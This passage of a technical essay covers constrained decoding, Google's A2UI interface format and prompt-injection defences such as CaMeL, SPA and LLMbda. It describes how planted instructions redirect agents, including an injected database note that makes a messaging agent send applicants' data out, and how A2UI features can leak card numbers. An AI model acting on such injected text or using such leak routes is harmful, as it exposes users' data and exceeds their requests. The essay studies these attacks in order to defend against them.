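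The checker caused the harm by rejecting valid programs. It doesn't allow a program to call a function before defining it, although TypeScript does. In one task, a model started to write a call to `isPalindrome`, which it would normally have defined further down. The checker accepted "is" and blocked the rest, so the model continued with `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is "not a number". The program compiled but gave wrong answers. As in the "in stock" example, the model had made a valid start but had no good way to continue. Without the checker, the smallest model wrote 4,231 programs that compiled, and the checker would have rejected 982 of them.

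Biagiola and colleagues then trained two of the models to write programs the checker accepts. This raised Qwen2.5 32B's constrained score to 77.6%, still below the unconstrained score of 82%. With an incomplete checker, it seems better to constrain only the second attempt, as Mündler and colleagues did.

### A forbidden space

TOML is simple enough for a complete grammar, and masking did no harm there. The smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, produced exactly the right file 48.1% of the time with the grammar and 31.3% without it. The figures for Qwen-2.5-32B were 41.3% and 40.3%. The newer Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 62.5% either way because it rarely made syntax mistakes. Enforcing a grammar to prevent accidental errors becomes less useful as models improve, but a grammar that excludes dangerous commands remains useful.

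Biagiola and colleagues also removed features from the TOML grammar one at a time. Forbidding comments or a shorthand for nested settings made almost no difference. When they forbade the optional space before an equals sign, so that a model had to write `copies= 6` instead of `copies = 6`, Qwen3-Coder-Next's score fell from 62.5% to 1.9%, and the model ran out of time on 86.5% of the tasks.

The space has no meaning in TOML, so the language without it has exactly the same expressive power. The model did badly because the mask forced it away from the way people normally write TOML. This complicates the rule of least power for AI-generated text. A designer can take away an ability without hurting the model, as with the nested shorthand, or ruin its output by changing something that a human programmer would adapt to in seconds. It is safer to choose a small language that models have seen often,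 or a subset that keeps the usual style. (The designers of A2UI, a format in which models describe user interfaces, moved away from strict structured output.)

### Does a required format make models reason worse?

In 2024 Tam and colleagues reported that models solved some problems less accurately when they had to reason inside a JSON structure than when they could reason freely. Many people took this as evidence that constrained decoding damages reasoning. Two later papers contain proofs that seem to conflict.

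Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *CRANE*, prove that a model can lose expressive power if the list of permitted outputs is finite. A model computes each token in a fixed number of layers, which are rounds of calculation that run one after another. The proof has three steps:

1. A finite list has a longest entry, of *N* tokens, say.
2. Producing one token takes at most *C* rounds in sequence, however long the question is. A longer question only means more work side by side within each round.
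3. The model therefore has at most *N* × *C* rounds for any question, and this number never grows.

Some problems appear to need more rounds as they get larger. One example is deciding whether a driver can get from one town to another on a map of one-way roads. Most theorists believe that no fixed number of rounds is enough for maps of every size, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, a model that may write only "yes" or "no" cannot solve this problem for every map.

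Banerjee and colleagues also prove that a model regains the lost power if the grammar lets it reason before giving its answer. The model can then write down one step of a calculation with each token, using as many tokens as the problem needs. For any Turing machine that finishes in a reasonable (polynomial) number of steps, some model can imitate it this way and still end with an answer in the required form.

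Both results assume a fixed number of layers, a precision that grows only slowly with the length of the question, and a model that always gives the same output for the same input. The second result shows only that a suitable model exists, not that any model in use reasons correctly. The first applies only to finite lists, as Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge, so it doesn't cover a JSON object with a text field of unlimited length. The same limit applies without a mask if a model writes only "yes" or "no" because the prompt asked for a short answer.

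Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking does not reduce accuracy under certain conditions. They hold the prompt and any reasoning before the answer fixed, and compare the final answer with and without a mask. If *Z*₁ is the total probability of the permitted tokens at the first step, *Z*₂ at the second, and so on, then for any permitted answer

probability with masking = probability without masking / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × …)

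No *Z* can be larger than 1, so the probability of a permitted answer can't fall. If the lamp is sold out, the chance of the right answer goes from 30% to 30% / (90% × 100%), or 33%. The proof assumes that the correct answer is permitted and that at least one permitted token always has a nonzero probability. The TypeScript checker excluded some correct programs, which violates the first assumption, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem also counts an answer in the wrong format as wrong, even if a person would understand it.

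This guarantee is weaker than "no harm" suggests, because the formula also applies to wrong answers. The wrong answer "in stock" rises from 6% to 6% / (90% × 10%), or 67%, so the shop's software is about eleven times as likely to receive a wrong answer it will accept. In this example, masking is right more often than a single unmasked attempt, but discarding invalid answers and trying again would be right 83% of the time, after about three attempts on average. A shop that can detect invalid answers and retry may prefer not to use the mask.

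The two proofs are compatible because they make different comparisons. Banerjee and colleagues compare a model that may reason before answering with one that may not, while Nguyen and colleagues compare two ways of choosing the answer after the same reasoning. A model that has to answer the road question immediately will do badly on large maps, but masking everything except "yes" and "no" won't make it less accurate.

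Both papers support letting the model reason freely and applying the grammar only to the answer. Banerjee and colleagues apply the grammar only between two markers, which the model learns to use from examples in the prompt. They tested nine models on school mathematics problems with letters in place of numbers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 29% of the problems both when the grammar applied throughout and when it reasoned freely with no grammar, and 38% with the combination. Across the nine models, the combination beat free reasoning alone by 2 to 10 percentage points.

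Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models and found a gap similar to the one Tam and colleagues reported. With masking in both cases, Qwen3-1.7B solved 63.4% of a set of school mathematics problems when it reasoned inside JSON, and 75.8% when it reasoned freely and then gave its answer in JSON. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the gap to the prompt's request for JSON, because adding a mask without changing the prompt did not lower accuracy. Their theorem doesn't cover reasoning inside JSON, where the mask also affects the reasoning. They show that constraints on reasoning can help or hurt, depending on which lines of thought are excluded. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped, but lowered one model's result on competition mathematics by 6.6%.

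The most reliable gains came from putting knowledge about the answer into the schema. In one task, models had to join the last letters of four names. Llama3-8B scored 53.6% after free reasoning, and enforcing valid JSON didn't change that. When the schema also required exactly four letters, the score rose to 71.0%. In one case, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then answered "oya". The schema forced it to add the missing letter.

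Some of the other gains reflect strict grading. When asked to reason inside JSON, Gemma2-9B scored 0% on the school mathematics problems without a mask and 86.7% with one. Nguyen and colleagues counted correct JSON as a failure if the model had wrapped it in the markers that chat programs use to display code, although a programmer could remove those markers with one line of code.

### Asking for structure instead of enforcing it

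Many requirements are too complicated for a grammar, so people state them in the prompt and hope that the model follows them. In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) measured how coding agents perform as such requirements accumulate. The agents had to build the server side of a small publishing website, with articles, comments and user accounts. The required behaviour was always the same, and 291 automatic checks tested it without regard to how the agent had organised the code.

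The 80 versions of the task covered eight *web frameworks*, which are libraries for building websites. At the lowest level, the prompt specified only the framework. Higher levels added one, two or three further requirements:

- a particular division of the code into four layers
- a particular database, PostgreSQL or SQLite
- a particular library for using the database.

Separate software checked whether the code met these requirements, and a program that broke one scored zero. Dente and colleagues tested seven models in two agent systems, though they ran the most expensive models on only 16 of the tasks.

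Among the eight combinations of model and system that passed more than half the checks at the lowest level, the average score fell by 30 percentage points from that level to the highest. The most robust, MiniMax-M2.5 in the OpenHands system, fell from 95.6% to 78.6%, while Qwen3-Coder-Next in the same system fell from 73.0% to 27.6%. Requiring PostgreSQL lowered scores by 19 points on average, SQLite by 14 and the layers by 9, while the database library made little difference.

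These were architectural requirements, and the agents could still use all of Python or JavaScript, so the study doesn't show that a weaker language makes agents worse. Some requirements also added work. For example, an agent required to use a database must write correct queries for it, when it could otherwise choose something simpler. The models date from 2025 and early 2026, so current ones may lose less performance.

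The results by framework are weak evidence in favour of simplicity. Agents averaged about 50% with Express, Koa and Flask, which do little automatically, and about 25% with Django and FastAPI, which rely on conventions that the code doesn't spell out. Hono is also minimal but came last, with 18.5%, perhaps because the models had seen few examples of the setup it needed.

Stricter enforcement would not have helped much. When Dente and colleagues ignored violations of the structural requirements, the average drop was still 28 points. Of the 194 failed attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Next that they classified, only 1% failed because the agent had broken a structural requirement. In 71%, the server started and the code had the right structure but did the wrong thing, such as returning the wrong articles from the database.

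## Generated user interfaces sent as data instead of code

An agent often needs to produce something much smaller than a website, such as a form with one box and a button. Suppose the shop's owner orders stock through an assistant app, and a lamp supplier's agent, which runs on the supplier's server, needs to know how many lamps to send. It could ask in text, but this is slow when there are several questions. Google's *Introducing A2UI* (2025) gives the example of a restaurant booking in which the user proposes a time, learns that it is taken, and has to ask which times are free. A form that lists the free times would avoid most of that conversation.

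The assistant app belongs to another company, so the supplier's agent can't draw on the owner's screen and has to send something for the app to display. Traditionally this meant sending HTML and JavaScript, which the app ran in a sandboxed *iframe*, a frame that shows one web page inside another. Google considered this heavy and thought the result rarely matched the app around it. In December 2025 it published A2UI (Agent to User Interface), a format meant to be "safe like data, but expressive like code".

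### A form written in JSON

The app's developers first choose a *catalog*, a list of the components, such as buttons and text boxes, that agents may use. An agent then sends JSON that names components from the catalog, and the app draws them with its own code. In version 1.0 of the format, the supplier's agent could send this:

```json
{
  "version": "1.0",
  "createSurface": {
    "surfaceId": "lamp_order",
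    "catalogId": "https://assistant.example/catalog",
    "components": [
      {"id": "root", "component": "Column", "children": ["amount", "send"]},
      {"id": "amount", "component": "TextField",
       "label": "How many lamps?", "value": {"@path": "/amount"}},
      {"id": "send", "component": "Button", "child": "send_label",
       "action": {"event": {"name": "order",
                            "context": {"amount": {"@path": "/amount"}}}}},
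      {"id": "send_label", "component": "Text", "text": "Order"}
    ]
  }
}
```

The column places a text box above a button. "@path" connects the box to a stored value, so if the owner types 40, the app stores 40. When the owner presses the button, the app sends the supplier's agent an event called "order" with the amount. The catalog's web address is only a name, and the app downloads nothing from it. The components form a flat list and refer to one another by ID because, as A2UI (2025) explains, models make more mistakes when they have to write a deeply nested structure in one pass.

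Suppose the agent adds a component called "Script" that contains JavaScript. The catalog has no such component, so the message fails the app's check. Under A2UI's *v1.0 Protocol Specification* (2025), the app should return a VALIDATION_FAILED error with the problem's location and a one-sentence explanation, so that the agent's model can correct the message. The JavaScript never runs, because the app has no code for drawing a "Script" and doesn't pass the text to a JavaScript interpreter.

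This protection depends on the app's drawing code. If the "Text" component inserted an agent's words into a web page as HTML, an agent could hide a script in a label, and the script would run with the app's permissions.

The catalog also can't prevent an agent from deceiving people with approved components. For example, a text box labelled "Bank password" is valid. One critic quoted by InfoQ (2026) predicted "UI impersonation attacks". In version 0.9, a message could include the agent's name and icon. A2UI (2025) made the software that coordinates several agents responsible for setting or checking them, so that one agent couldn't pose as another. Version 1.0 removed the part of the message that held these fields, so the app has to show who sent a form in some other way.

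### How the format grew

Version 0.8, the first public version, had very little logic. A component could only show a stored value unchanged. To show a date in the owner's preferred style, the supplier's server had to format it and send the finished text. An agent could check what someone typed by attaching a regular expression to a text box.

Version 0.9, released in April 2026, added functions. The app's developers write the functions and list them in the catalog, and agents call them by name. The format's basic catalog has 14, including ones that recognise an email address or format an amount of money. Agents can attach several checks to a text box or a button and combine them with "and", "or" and "not". For instance, the order button can stay disabled until the owner has accepted the terms and entered either an email address or a phone number.

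Agents can also put expressions inside text, and expressions inside those expressions:

```
Deliver by ${formatDate(value:${/day}, format:'yyyy-MM-dd')}
```

The app looks up the stored day, formats it and inserts the result. In an early draft, described in A2UI's *Evolution Guide*, this worked in any text that could be connected to stored data. Version 1.0 and the later text of the 0.9 specification define it only for text that an agent passes to the `formatString` function. The narrower rule avoids a mistake like that of Log4j, which searched every message for special notation. A product name containing `${` appears as ordinary text unless the agent has pasted it into a string for `formatString`.

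In version 1.0, released on 11 November 2026, the agent and the app can call each other's functions. Motwani (2026), in *A2UI 1.0*, gives the example of a flight picker that checks availability while the customer is using it. The new calls came with new rules:

- The catalog states whether the app, the agent or both may start each function. If the developers don't specify this, agents can't call the function directly, though they can still use it in a form.
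- The developers can require a user's gesture, such as a click, before a function runs. The function that opens a web address requires one.
- Before the app carries out an agent's call, it checks any function calls written inside the arguments. Otherwise an agent could hide a forbidden function inside a permitted one. The app also refuses calls nested more deeply than its own limit, which the specification leaves to each app.

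Version 1.0 also weakened one part of the language, its regular expressions. An agent's regular expression runs on the user's device, where a slow one could freeze the app. The format now forbids backreferences, and the app must reject patterns that could make a backtracking interpreter very slow, such as `(a+)+$`. This check also rejects some harmless patterns, such as `(ab+)+`, which can match a text in only one way. It permits a pattern like the one that took Stack Overflow offline, but any text longer than 4,096 characters fails to match. The worst case for that pattern is therefore about 4,096 × 4,097 / 2, or 8.4 million steps, compared with 200 million in the outage.

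### Combining functions and affecting the outside world

Most of the additions give agents more ways to combine functions without letting them affect anything new. Formatting a date or joining two checks with "and" changes nothing outside the form.

Combinations of components can still use a lot of memory and processing time. An agent can tell the app to repeat a component for every item in a list, and that component can be another list. If an agent nests nine lists that all repeat over the same ten items, a short message produces 10^9 pieces of text, as in the "billion laughs" attack. Version 1.0 sets no maximum number of components, so each app needs its own limit.

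Some additions increase the agent's authority. Version 0.9 let agents open web addresses, which could send the owner to a malicious site. Version 1.0 added the requirement that the owner click a button first, but the agent writes the button's label, so the owner may click without knowing what will happen.

The calls from the app to the agent are a larger change. In version 0.9, the app was supposed to keep what people typed until they did something like pressing a button. In 1.0, if a form uses a function that the app doesn't have, the app treats the function as the agent's and sends the call there. A check on a text box can trigger this without a click. Suppose the supplier's form asks for a card number and checks it with an invented function called "verifyCard". The app may then send the supplier the number while the owner is still typing, even if the owner never presses the button. An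 app could prevent this by refusing forms that name functions missing from its catalog, which the specification allows but doesn't require.

An agent can also leak a user's data by combining two features that are harmless on their own. The basic catalog includes a component that shows a picture from a web address. If an app lets agents build that address with the formatString function, the supplier's agent can use an address on its own server that ends in `${/card}`. Each time the stored card number changes, the app requests a new picture, and the request contains the number. The app's developers can prevent this by accepting pictures only from servers they trust, but they would probably miss the problem if they reviewed the component and the function separately.

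Google's description of the format is therefore only partly right. A2UI is "safe like data" if every combination of catalog items that an agent can write is harmless. This was much easier to check in version 0.8, where agents could hardly combine anything. "Expressive like code" is an exaggeration, because agents can't define functions or write open-ended loops. If the supplier wants the form to calculate shipping costs and the catalog has no function for that, the supplier's server must do the calculation or the app's developers must add a function.

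### Checking messages after the model writes them

Google designed version 0.8 for constrained decoding, which AI companies offer as "structured output". The schemas that these services accept are limited, so the format stored some data in an awkward way. A customer's name looked like this:

```json
[{"key": "name", "valueString": "Alice"}]
```

Version 0.9 of A2UI represents a name simply as `{"name": "Alice"}`, which is closer to the JSON that models have seen in training. Developers now put the catalog and some examples in the prompt and ask the model to follow them. This allows richer catalogs but, according to A2UI, requires more complicated checking, because the model can write an invalid message. When that happens, software has to repair the message or ask the model to try again.

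Google's *A2UI v0.9* (2026) introduced a library that reads, repairs and checks the JSON while the model is still generating it, so the user can see the first components before the last are finished. Repairing a message involves guessing its intended content, and a wrong guess can still produce a valid message. For example, if the model leaves out which value a text box belongs to, no general rule can supply the right one.

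A JSON schema can't express some requirements. A developer may want a menu to contain only menu items, but the components are in a flat list, and a schema can't follow the IDs to check what the menu contains. In A2UI's *v1.0 Evolution Guide*, the catalog can instead specify which components may contain which others, and the app checks these rules when it assembles the form.

Giving up constrained decoding probably hurt reliability more than security. Constrained decoding runs on the supplier's server, so the assistant app can't tell whether it was used, and a hostile supplier would turn it off. The app therefore had to check every message even in version 0.8. It shouldn't rely on checks on the agent's side, which may be lenient. For example, Genkit's *Generative UI (A2UI)*, the documentation for an agent-building toolkit, lists "warn" as the default validation setting.

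The app also needs something to show when a message keeps failing. Brian Love, an architect quoted by InfoQ, proposed keeping a fixed catalog and falling back to a predictable result. In the lamp example, the app could show a plain order form that its developers made in advance.

### MCP Apps

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting language models to tools and data. Its MCP Apps extension lets a tool supply a web page, usually written in advance, which the assistant shows in a sandboxed iframe. This resembles the older method that Google wanted to avoid. The table compares the two in their usual forms.

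| | A2UI | MCP Apps |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | The app's own buttons, fonts and accessibility features | Whatever the page's author designed |
| Flexibility | The components and functions in the catalog | Anything a web page can do inside the frame |
| What the app can inspect | The name and contents of every component | The page's source code |
| Main protection | The catalog | The sandbox |

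A2UI suits a short form better because the owner gets the same kind of button from every supplier, and a screen reader can use the labels that the app already provides. The uniform appearance is a drawback for companies that want their own look. InfoQ mentions a Reddit post warning that "every UI will become the same".

The assistant can also examine an A2UI form before showing it. It could refuse any form with a text box labelled "password", although a supplier might get around this with a different label. With a web page, the assistant would have to work out what the JavaScript will do, since a script can add the box after the page has opened. But the sandbox offers some protection that A2UI lacks. The code that draws A2UI components normally runs as part of the app, so a bug in it may expose the owner's other data, whereas a similar bug in an MCP App should affect only what is inside the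 frame.

Developers can use both. In a later post, Google demonstrates an A2UI form in which one component is a frame for an MCP App. The form's JSON includes the complete program for the game Pong as an input to that component. The program moves the ball and paddles inside the frame. When a player scores, the agent is notified and updates two score cards outside the frame, which the host app draws itself.

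The message is still valid A2UI, but any agent allowed to use this component can now send the app a program of its choice. Only the sandbox limits what that program can do. So an app's use of A2UI doesn't guarantee that agents can send it only data, and checking this requires reading the catalog.

The combination also works in reverse, because the code that draws A2UI can run inside an MCP App. According to Motwani, this allows A2UI forms to appear in assistants such as Claude and Gemini. The supplier can then provide both the catalog and the drawing code, and the assistant shows the result in a frame like any other web page. The supplier's developers still benefit from a small language that their model can write, but the assistant no longer controls which components the form may contain.

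## Agents that must write their plan before they read untrusted text

An app can examine a whole A2UI form before showing any of it, but nobody can examine all of an ordinary agent's actions in advance, because the agent chooses each one only after reading the result of the last. Researchers call this design ReAct, for "reasoning and acting". Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that ReAct is the wrong default for agents that use websites. They want the agent to write a complete program from the user's request first, and to interact with the web only by running that program.

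### Buying headphones with and without a fixed program

Suppose a user asks an agent to add the best noise-cancelling headphones under $200 to a shopping cart. A ReAct agent would search the shop, open a few product pages, compare the descriptions and reviews, and add the pair it ranks highest. Before choosing each action, it reads text written mostly by sellers, reviewers and advertisers. A prompt injection in a review could make it ignore the budget and buy a $2,000 pair, or do something unrelated to headphones using any account the user is logged in to. Such an attack changes the agent's *control flow*, the choice and order of its steps, rather than the values those steps handle.

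In the design that Piet and colleagues recommend, the model sees the request and a description of the shop's functions, but none of the shop's pages. It might write this:

```python
items = search("noise cancelling headphones")
affordable = [item for item in items if item.price < 200]
best = max(affordable, key=lambda item: item.rating)
add_to_cart(best.id)
```

Ordinary software then runs the four lines. No model reads the reviews, so an instruction hidden in one has no effect. The program also has no step that sends an email or opens another site, and nothing on the shop's pages can add one. A seller can still mislead the program by buying fake five-star ratings, which would also mislead a human shopper.

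This protection comes from writing the program before the agent reads untrusted text, so the language can be fairly powerful as long as it can't run data as instructions. Python has an eval function like JavaScript's, and if the program passed a review to it, the reviewer could add new steps. Piet and colleagues would disable eval and everything like it.

### How CaMeL handles text that somebody has to read

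Many tasks require interpreting untrusted text. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. In 2023, Willison had proposed using two models for such tasks. One plans and can use tools but never sees untrusted text, which is read by a second model that has no tools and can only return an answer.

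Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out a gap in this proposal. An attacker's email can still trick the reading model into returning the wrong address, and the assistant will then carry out the right step with the wrong recipient. Their system CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", closes the gap by tracking where each value came from. They described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). For Bob's reminder, the planning model might write:

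```python
message = get_last_email()
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's address?", message, EmailAddress)
send_email(to=address, text="Reminder: we meet tomorrow")
```

CaMeL runs it as follows:

1. The planning model writes the program from the user's request alone, in a restricted version of Python. The researchers chose Python because models already write it well.
2. CaMeL's own interpreter fetches the email and passes it to the reading model, which has to return something in the form of an email address.
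3. The interpreter records that `message` came from outside and that `address` depends on it.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a short Python function. The policy might allow the email if the user already trusts that recipient, and otherwise ask the user to approve it.

The gateway that checks an agent's tool calls against Cedar policies works at the same point, but it usually can't determine where the model got a value.

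CaMeL also has a privacy benefit. The planning model never sees the user's emails, and the reading model has an easier job, so a small model on the user's own computer may be enough for the reading. But someone has to write and maintain the policies, and people asked to approve too many actions start approving all of them. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, still finds such policies hard to think through.

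CaMeL checks its policies against one tool call at a time. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole program before any tool runs. For example, a company's security agent might have to investigate an alert and then disconnect the affected computer, which company rules allow only after approval. If the program lacks the approval step, CaMeL detects the omission only at the end of a long investigation. CaMeLoT translates the program into a machine with a fixed number of states and searches it for a path that breaks the rule. Any such path is described to the planning model, which can then add the missing step.

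The translation is practical partly because CaMeL's Python leaves out arbitrary "while" loops. CaMeLoT assumes that each remaining loop could repeat any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe program. Easier analysis is the clearest benefit of the weaker language so far. Leaving out "while" loops doesn't make the plan any more fixed, because a program that had them would also be written before the agent reads untrusted text.

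### What CaMeL costs

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks involving office work, Slack messages, banking and travel. Researchers run the tasks normally, then repeat them with attacks hidden in the text that the tools return. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compare CaMeL's published results for the model GPT-4o with an undefended agent:

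| GPT-4o on AgentDojo | No defence | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, no attack | 83.0% | 53.6% |
| Tasks solved during attacks | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 57.7% | 0% |

CaMeL is much less useful than an undefended agent when there is no attack, but not during one, because attacks also distract the undefended agent from its task. On the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reran CaMeL and found a larger loss of usefulness. CaMeL again stopped all 629 attacks but solved only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw solved 59.

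Much of the loss can come from the policies. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, it succeeded in 32 of the 48 runs without the policies and in 18 with them. With MiMo-v2.5, it succeeded in 34 without them and in 18 with them. The policies did stop some attacks. Without them, the attack succeeded in four of MiMo-v2.5's 382 completed attack runs, and with them it never did.

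Garby and colleagues also sorted the 144 combinations of banking task and attack. In 97 of them (about two-thirds), the attack needs a tool call that a program for the user's task would not normally contain. Writing the program first should stop those attacks without any policy.

Committing to a program early can make agents less likely to complete their tasks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested groups of cooperating agents on industrial maintenance tasks, with CaMeL's policies off. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the need for another step became clear only after a tool had returned its result. Stronger models are apparently better at anticipating these results. The programs also have to handle data that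 the planning model hasn't seen, so the researchers had to document the exact form of every tool's output.

The zero attack success rates are weaker evidence of security than they appear. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also recorded no successful attacks using only a model that deletes suspicious text from each tool result, and their agent solved 74.1% of the ordinary tasks. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' version of AgentDojo, no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without an added defence. Both groups warn that the benchmark's attacks are too weak to show how an agent would fare against an attacker who adapts to its defences.

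The case for CaMeL therefore rests mainly on its design. A filter that has caught every known attack may miss the next one, and Willison argues that even 99% is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the other 1%. If CaMeL's interpreter works correctly, an email cannot add a step to the program, however it is worded, because the program was written before the email was read.

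### A smaller planning language

CaMeL's Python is already restricted, but Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, thought it was still too hard to analyse. Python programs can jump elsewhere when an error occurs, inspect and alter themselves, and change the type of a variable as they run. They proposed, but didn't build, a specialised language with bounded loops, simple conditions and plain function calls, whose types would record where each value may go.

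Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, built something close to it. In their system the model writes its plan in JSON, using only six kinds of step:

- fetch a result stored during an earlier request
- call a tool
- give text to a reading model that has no tools
- show something to the user
- choose between two branches
- repeat some steps for each item in a list.

A plan can't do arithmetic, fill in a text template or define a function. Its conditions can only compare two values or check that one exists. Software can therefore determine from the plan's text which values each step depends on. Before anything runs, a checker gives every value one label for secrecy and another for trustworthiness. A value that depends on several others is as secret as the most secret of them and only as trustworthy as the least trustworthy. Every step inside a branch also inherits the labels of the condition that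 led to it.

For example, a plan might call for reading an account number from an invoice and paying that account. The invoice is untrusted, so the account number is too, even after the reading model has extracted it. If the payment tool accepts only trusted values, the checker rejects the plan and no tool runs.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA with a small model, GPT-5.4 nano. Without the label checks, it solved 53.0% of AgentDojo's tasks, and four of 949 attacks (0.4%) succeeded. With the checks, no attack succeeded, but it solved only 29.0% of the tasks. The checks stopped about 53% of all runs, mostly because the plan used something from an untrusted tool result in a sensitive action. That is a lot of lost work for blocking four attacks, although a better test might include many more that only the checks would stop. Girrens and Wang don't report how the same model performs as an ordinary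 agent, so we can't tell how much the small language itself reduces the share of tasks solved.

The headphones task shows how making a language too weak can reduce security. A SPA plan can loop through the list of products, but any variable it sets inside the loop disappears when the loop ends, so it can't store the best pair so far. Unless the shop's search function can filter by price and sort by rating, the plan has to leave the choice to the reading model. That model reads whatever the sellers have written, so a seller can try to influence the choice, which the Python program made by comparing numbers.

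### A powerful language with a proof

Garby and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach. Their language, LLMbda, extends the lambda calculus, which is Turing-complete. A program can send a message to a model, run the reply as code, copy the conversation or clear it. Every value has a label for its source and secrecy, and each rule for running a program also specifies what happens to the labels.

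Garby and colleagues proved that changing only the untrusted inputs to an LLMbda program doesn't change the probability of any result labelled as trusted, except that it may affect whether the program finishes. The theorem is about probabilities because models choose their words partly at random. In the same way, changing a secret can't affect what the public sees. The proof covers every program in the language, including those that run code written by a model. A computer checked it in Lean, a language for writing proofs, and the interpreter in the proof is the same one that calls the model.

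So a planning language can offer a strong guarantee without being weak, provided that its interpreter tracks every value correctly. Such tracking is hard to get right. Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking, including a version of a problem known since the 1970s. Suppose a program sets a public marker to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a customer's secret balance is low. CaMeL labels the marker as secret when it changes. If the balance is high, the marker stays "yes" and public, so anyone who sees it can tell that the balance is high.

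Some legitimate tasks need an exception to the rules. For example, to find a friend's payment details on their website and send them $50, an agent has to use an untrusted value in a payment. LLMbda allows this with an "endorse" instruction, which relabels a value as trusted. The model has to decide where to use it before reading any outside text, and a reviewer can find every use in the program.

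Garby and colleagues' agent succeeded in 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. CaMeL without policies succeeded in 32, but the samples are small, so that difference could be chance. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Removing "endorse" blocked these attacks but also made some ordinary tasks impossible. For Qwen3.7-plus, successful runs fell from 36 to 30.

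The models had never seen LLMbda and had trouble writing it. In one demonstration, GPT-5.2 needed three attempts to write a valid program to multiply the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, even with a summary of the syntax. The agent therefore tests its program in a simulated bank, where nothing it reads comes from an attacker, and runs it on the real bank only once it judges the program ready. Any new planning language would probably need a similar simulation, at least until models had seen enough examples of the language.

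### Agents that ask other agents for help

An agent can call another agent as a tool. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not protect the group. In one test, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The coordinator got the records from a database agent, had a reading model summarise them, and called a messaging agent to send the summary.

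The coordinator put the summary in the same text as its request. The messaging agent's planning model treated all of this text as coming from its user, including an instruction that an attacker had planted in the database. The model then wrote a program with an extra step that sent the applicants' data to an outside address. Each agent followed its own fixed program, but the messaging agent's program was based partly on the attacker's text. This is much the same mistake as pasting a customer's text into an SQL query.

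Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that the weakness exists in any hierarchy of two or more agents in which some tool returns untrusted text and the agents can pass one tool's result to another. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction and a set of named values. The messaging agent's planning model receives only an instruction to send the provided content to the recipient, and the program it writes fetches the content when it runs. The interpreter blocks any request whose instruction depends on a tool's output.

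They tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. In the industrial tasks, the extra separation lowered the task success rate by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. The separation seems well worth adding for anyone who already accepts CaMeL's drawbacks.

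### How much the program should be able to express

Piet and colleagues describe the choice of language as a trade-off between two extremes. If a program can call any sub-agent and carry out whatever it returns, it can recreate the ReAct loop, including its vulnerability to prompt injection. A program that can't call a model at all is safe from prompt injection, but it can't judge whether a review is negative. They recommend a language between these extremes, in which programs can call models that have no tools and return only values of a declared type.

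To estimate how many tasks would fit this approach, they examined WebArena, a benchmark of 860 tasks on websites built to resemble real ones. Six annotators judged whether someone could write a program for each task in advance, knowing only the request and the site's functions. For each site, one annotator labelled all the tasks, then the whole group reviewed the labels and settled disagreements.

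| Site | Tasks | Fixed program with no model calls | Fixed program with tool-less model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 192 | 80% | 20% |
| Wikipedia | 23 | 9% | 91% |
| Discussion forum | 129 | 82% | 18% |
| Map | 128 | 79% | 21% |
| GitLab (software projects) | 204 | 91% | 9% |
| Shop management | 184 | 82% | 18% |
| All | 860 | 81% | 19% |

Wikipedia differs from the rest because its facts are mostly in prose, so a program needs a model to find a person's birthplace. The shop has a similar problem when a user wants the cheapest dock with at least 11 slots and sellers describe the slots differently.

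According to the annotators, none of the 860 tasks required the agent to change its plan after reading a page. But nobody ran an agent on them, and the annotators assumed that every site had a complete set of well-documented functions. In reality, the forum's interface has 16 functions, which are enough for only 33% of its tasks, and GitLab's has hundreds, but some actions still require its web pages. The finding also depends on the benchmark, which apparently has no requests like "read my emails and complete all the action items inside them".

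Developers can fill the gaps by writing functions that operate a site's pages, but must repair them when the site changes. If an AI writes the functions after looking at live pages, a prompt injection on one of those pages could corrupt a function that many later programs use. Piet and colleagues therefore want someone to check generated functions before any agent relies on them.

The developers also have to decide how much each function does. With a function that searches the whole catalogue, the headphones program can be four lines long, whereas a program that could only click and scroll would have to handle every page of results. A single "checkout" function would be simpler still, but it might choose the delivery method without the user's input. A weak planning language may therefore depend on powerful functions, whose safety someone has to judge.

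### When there are no functions to call

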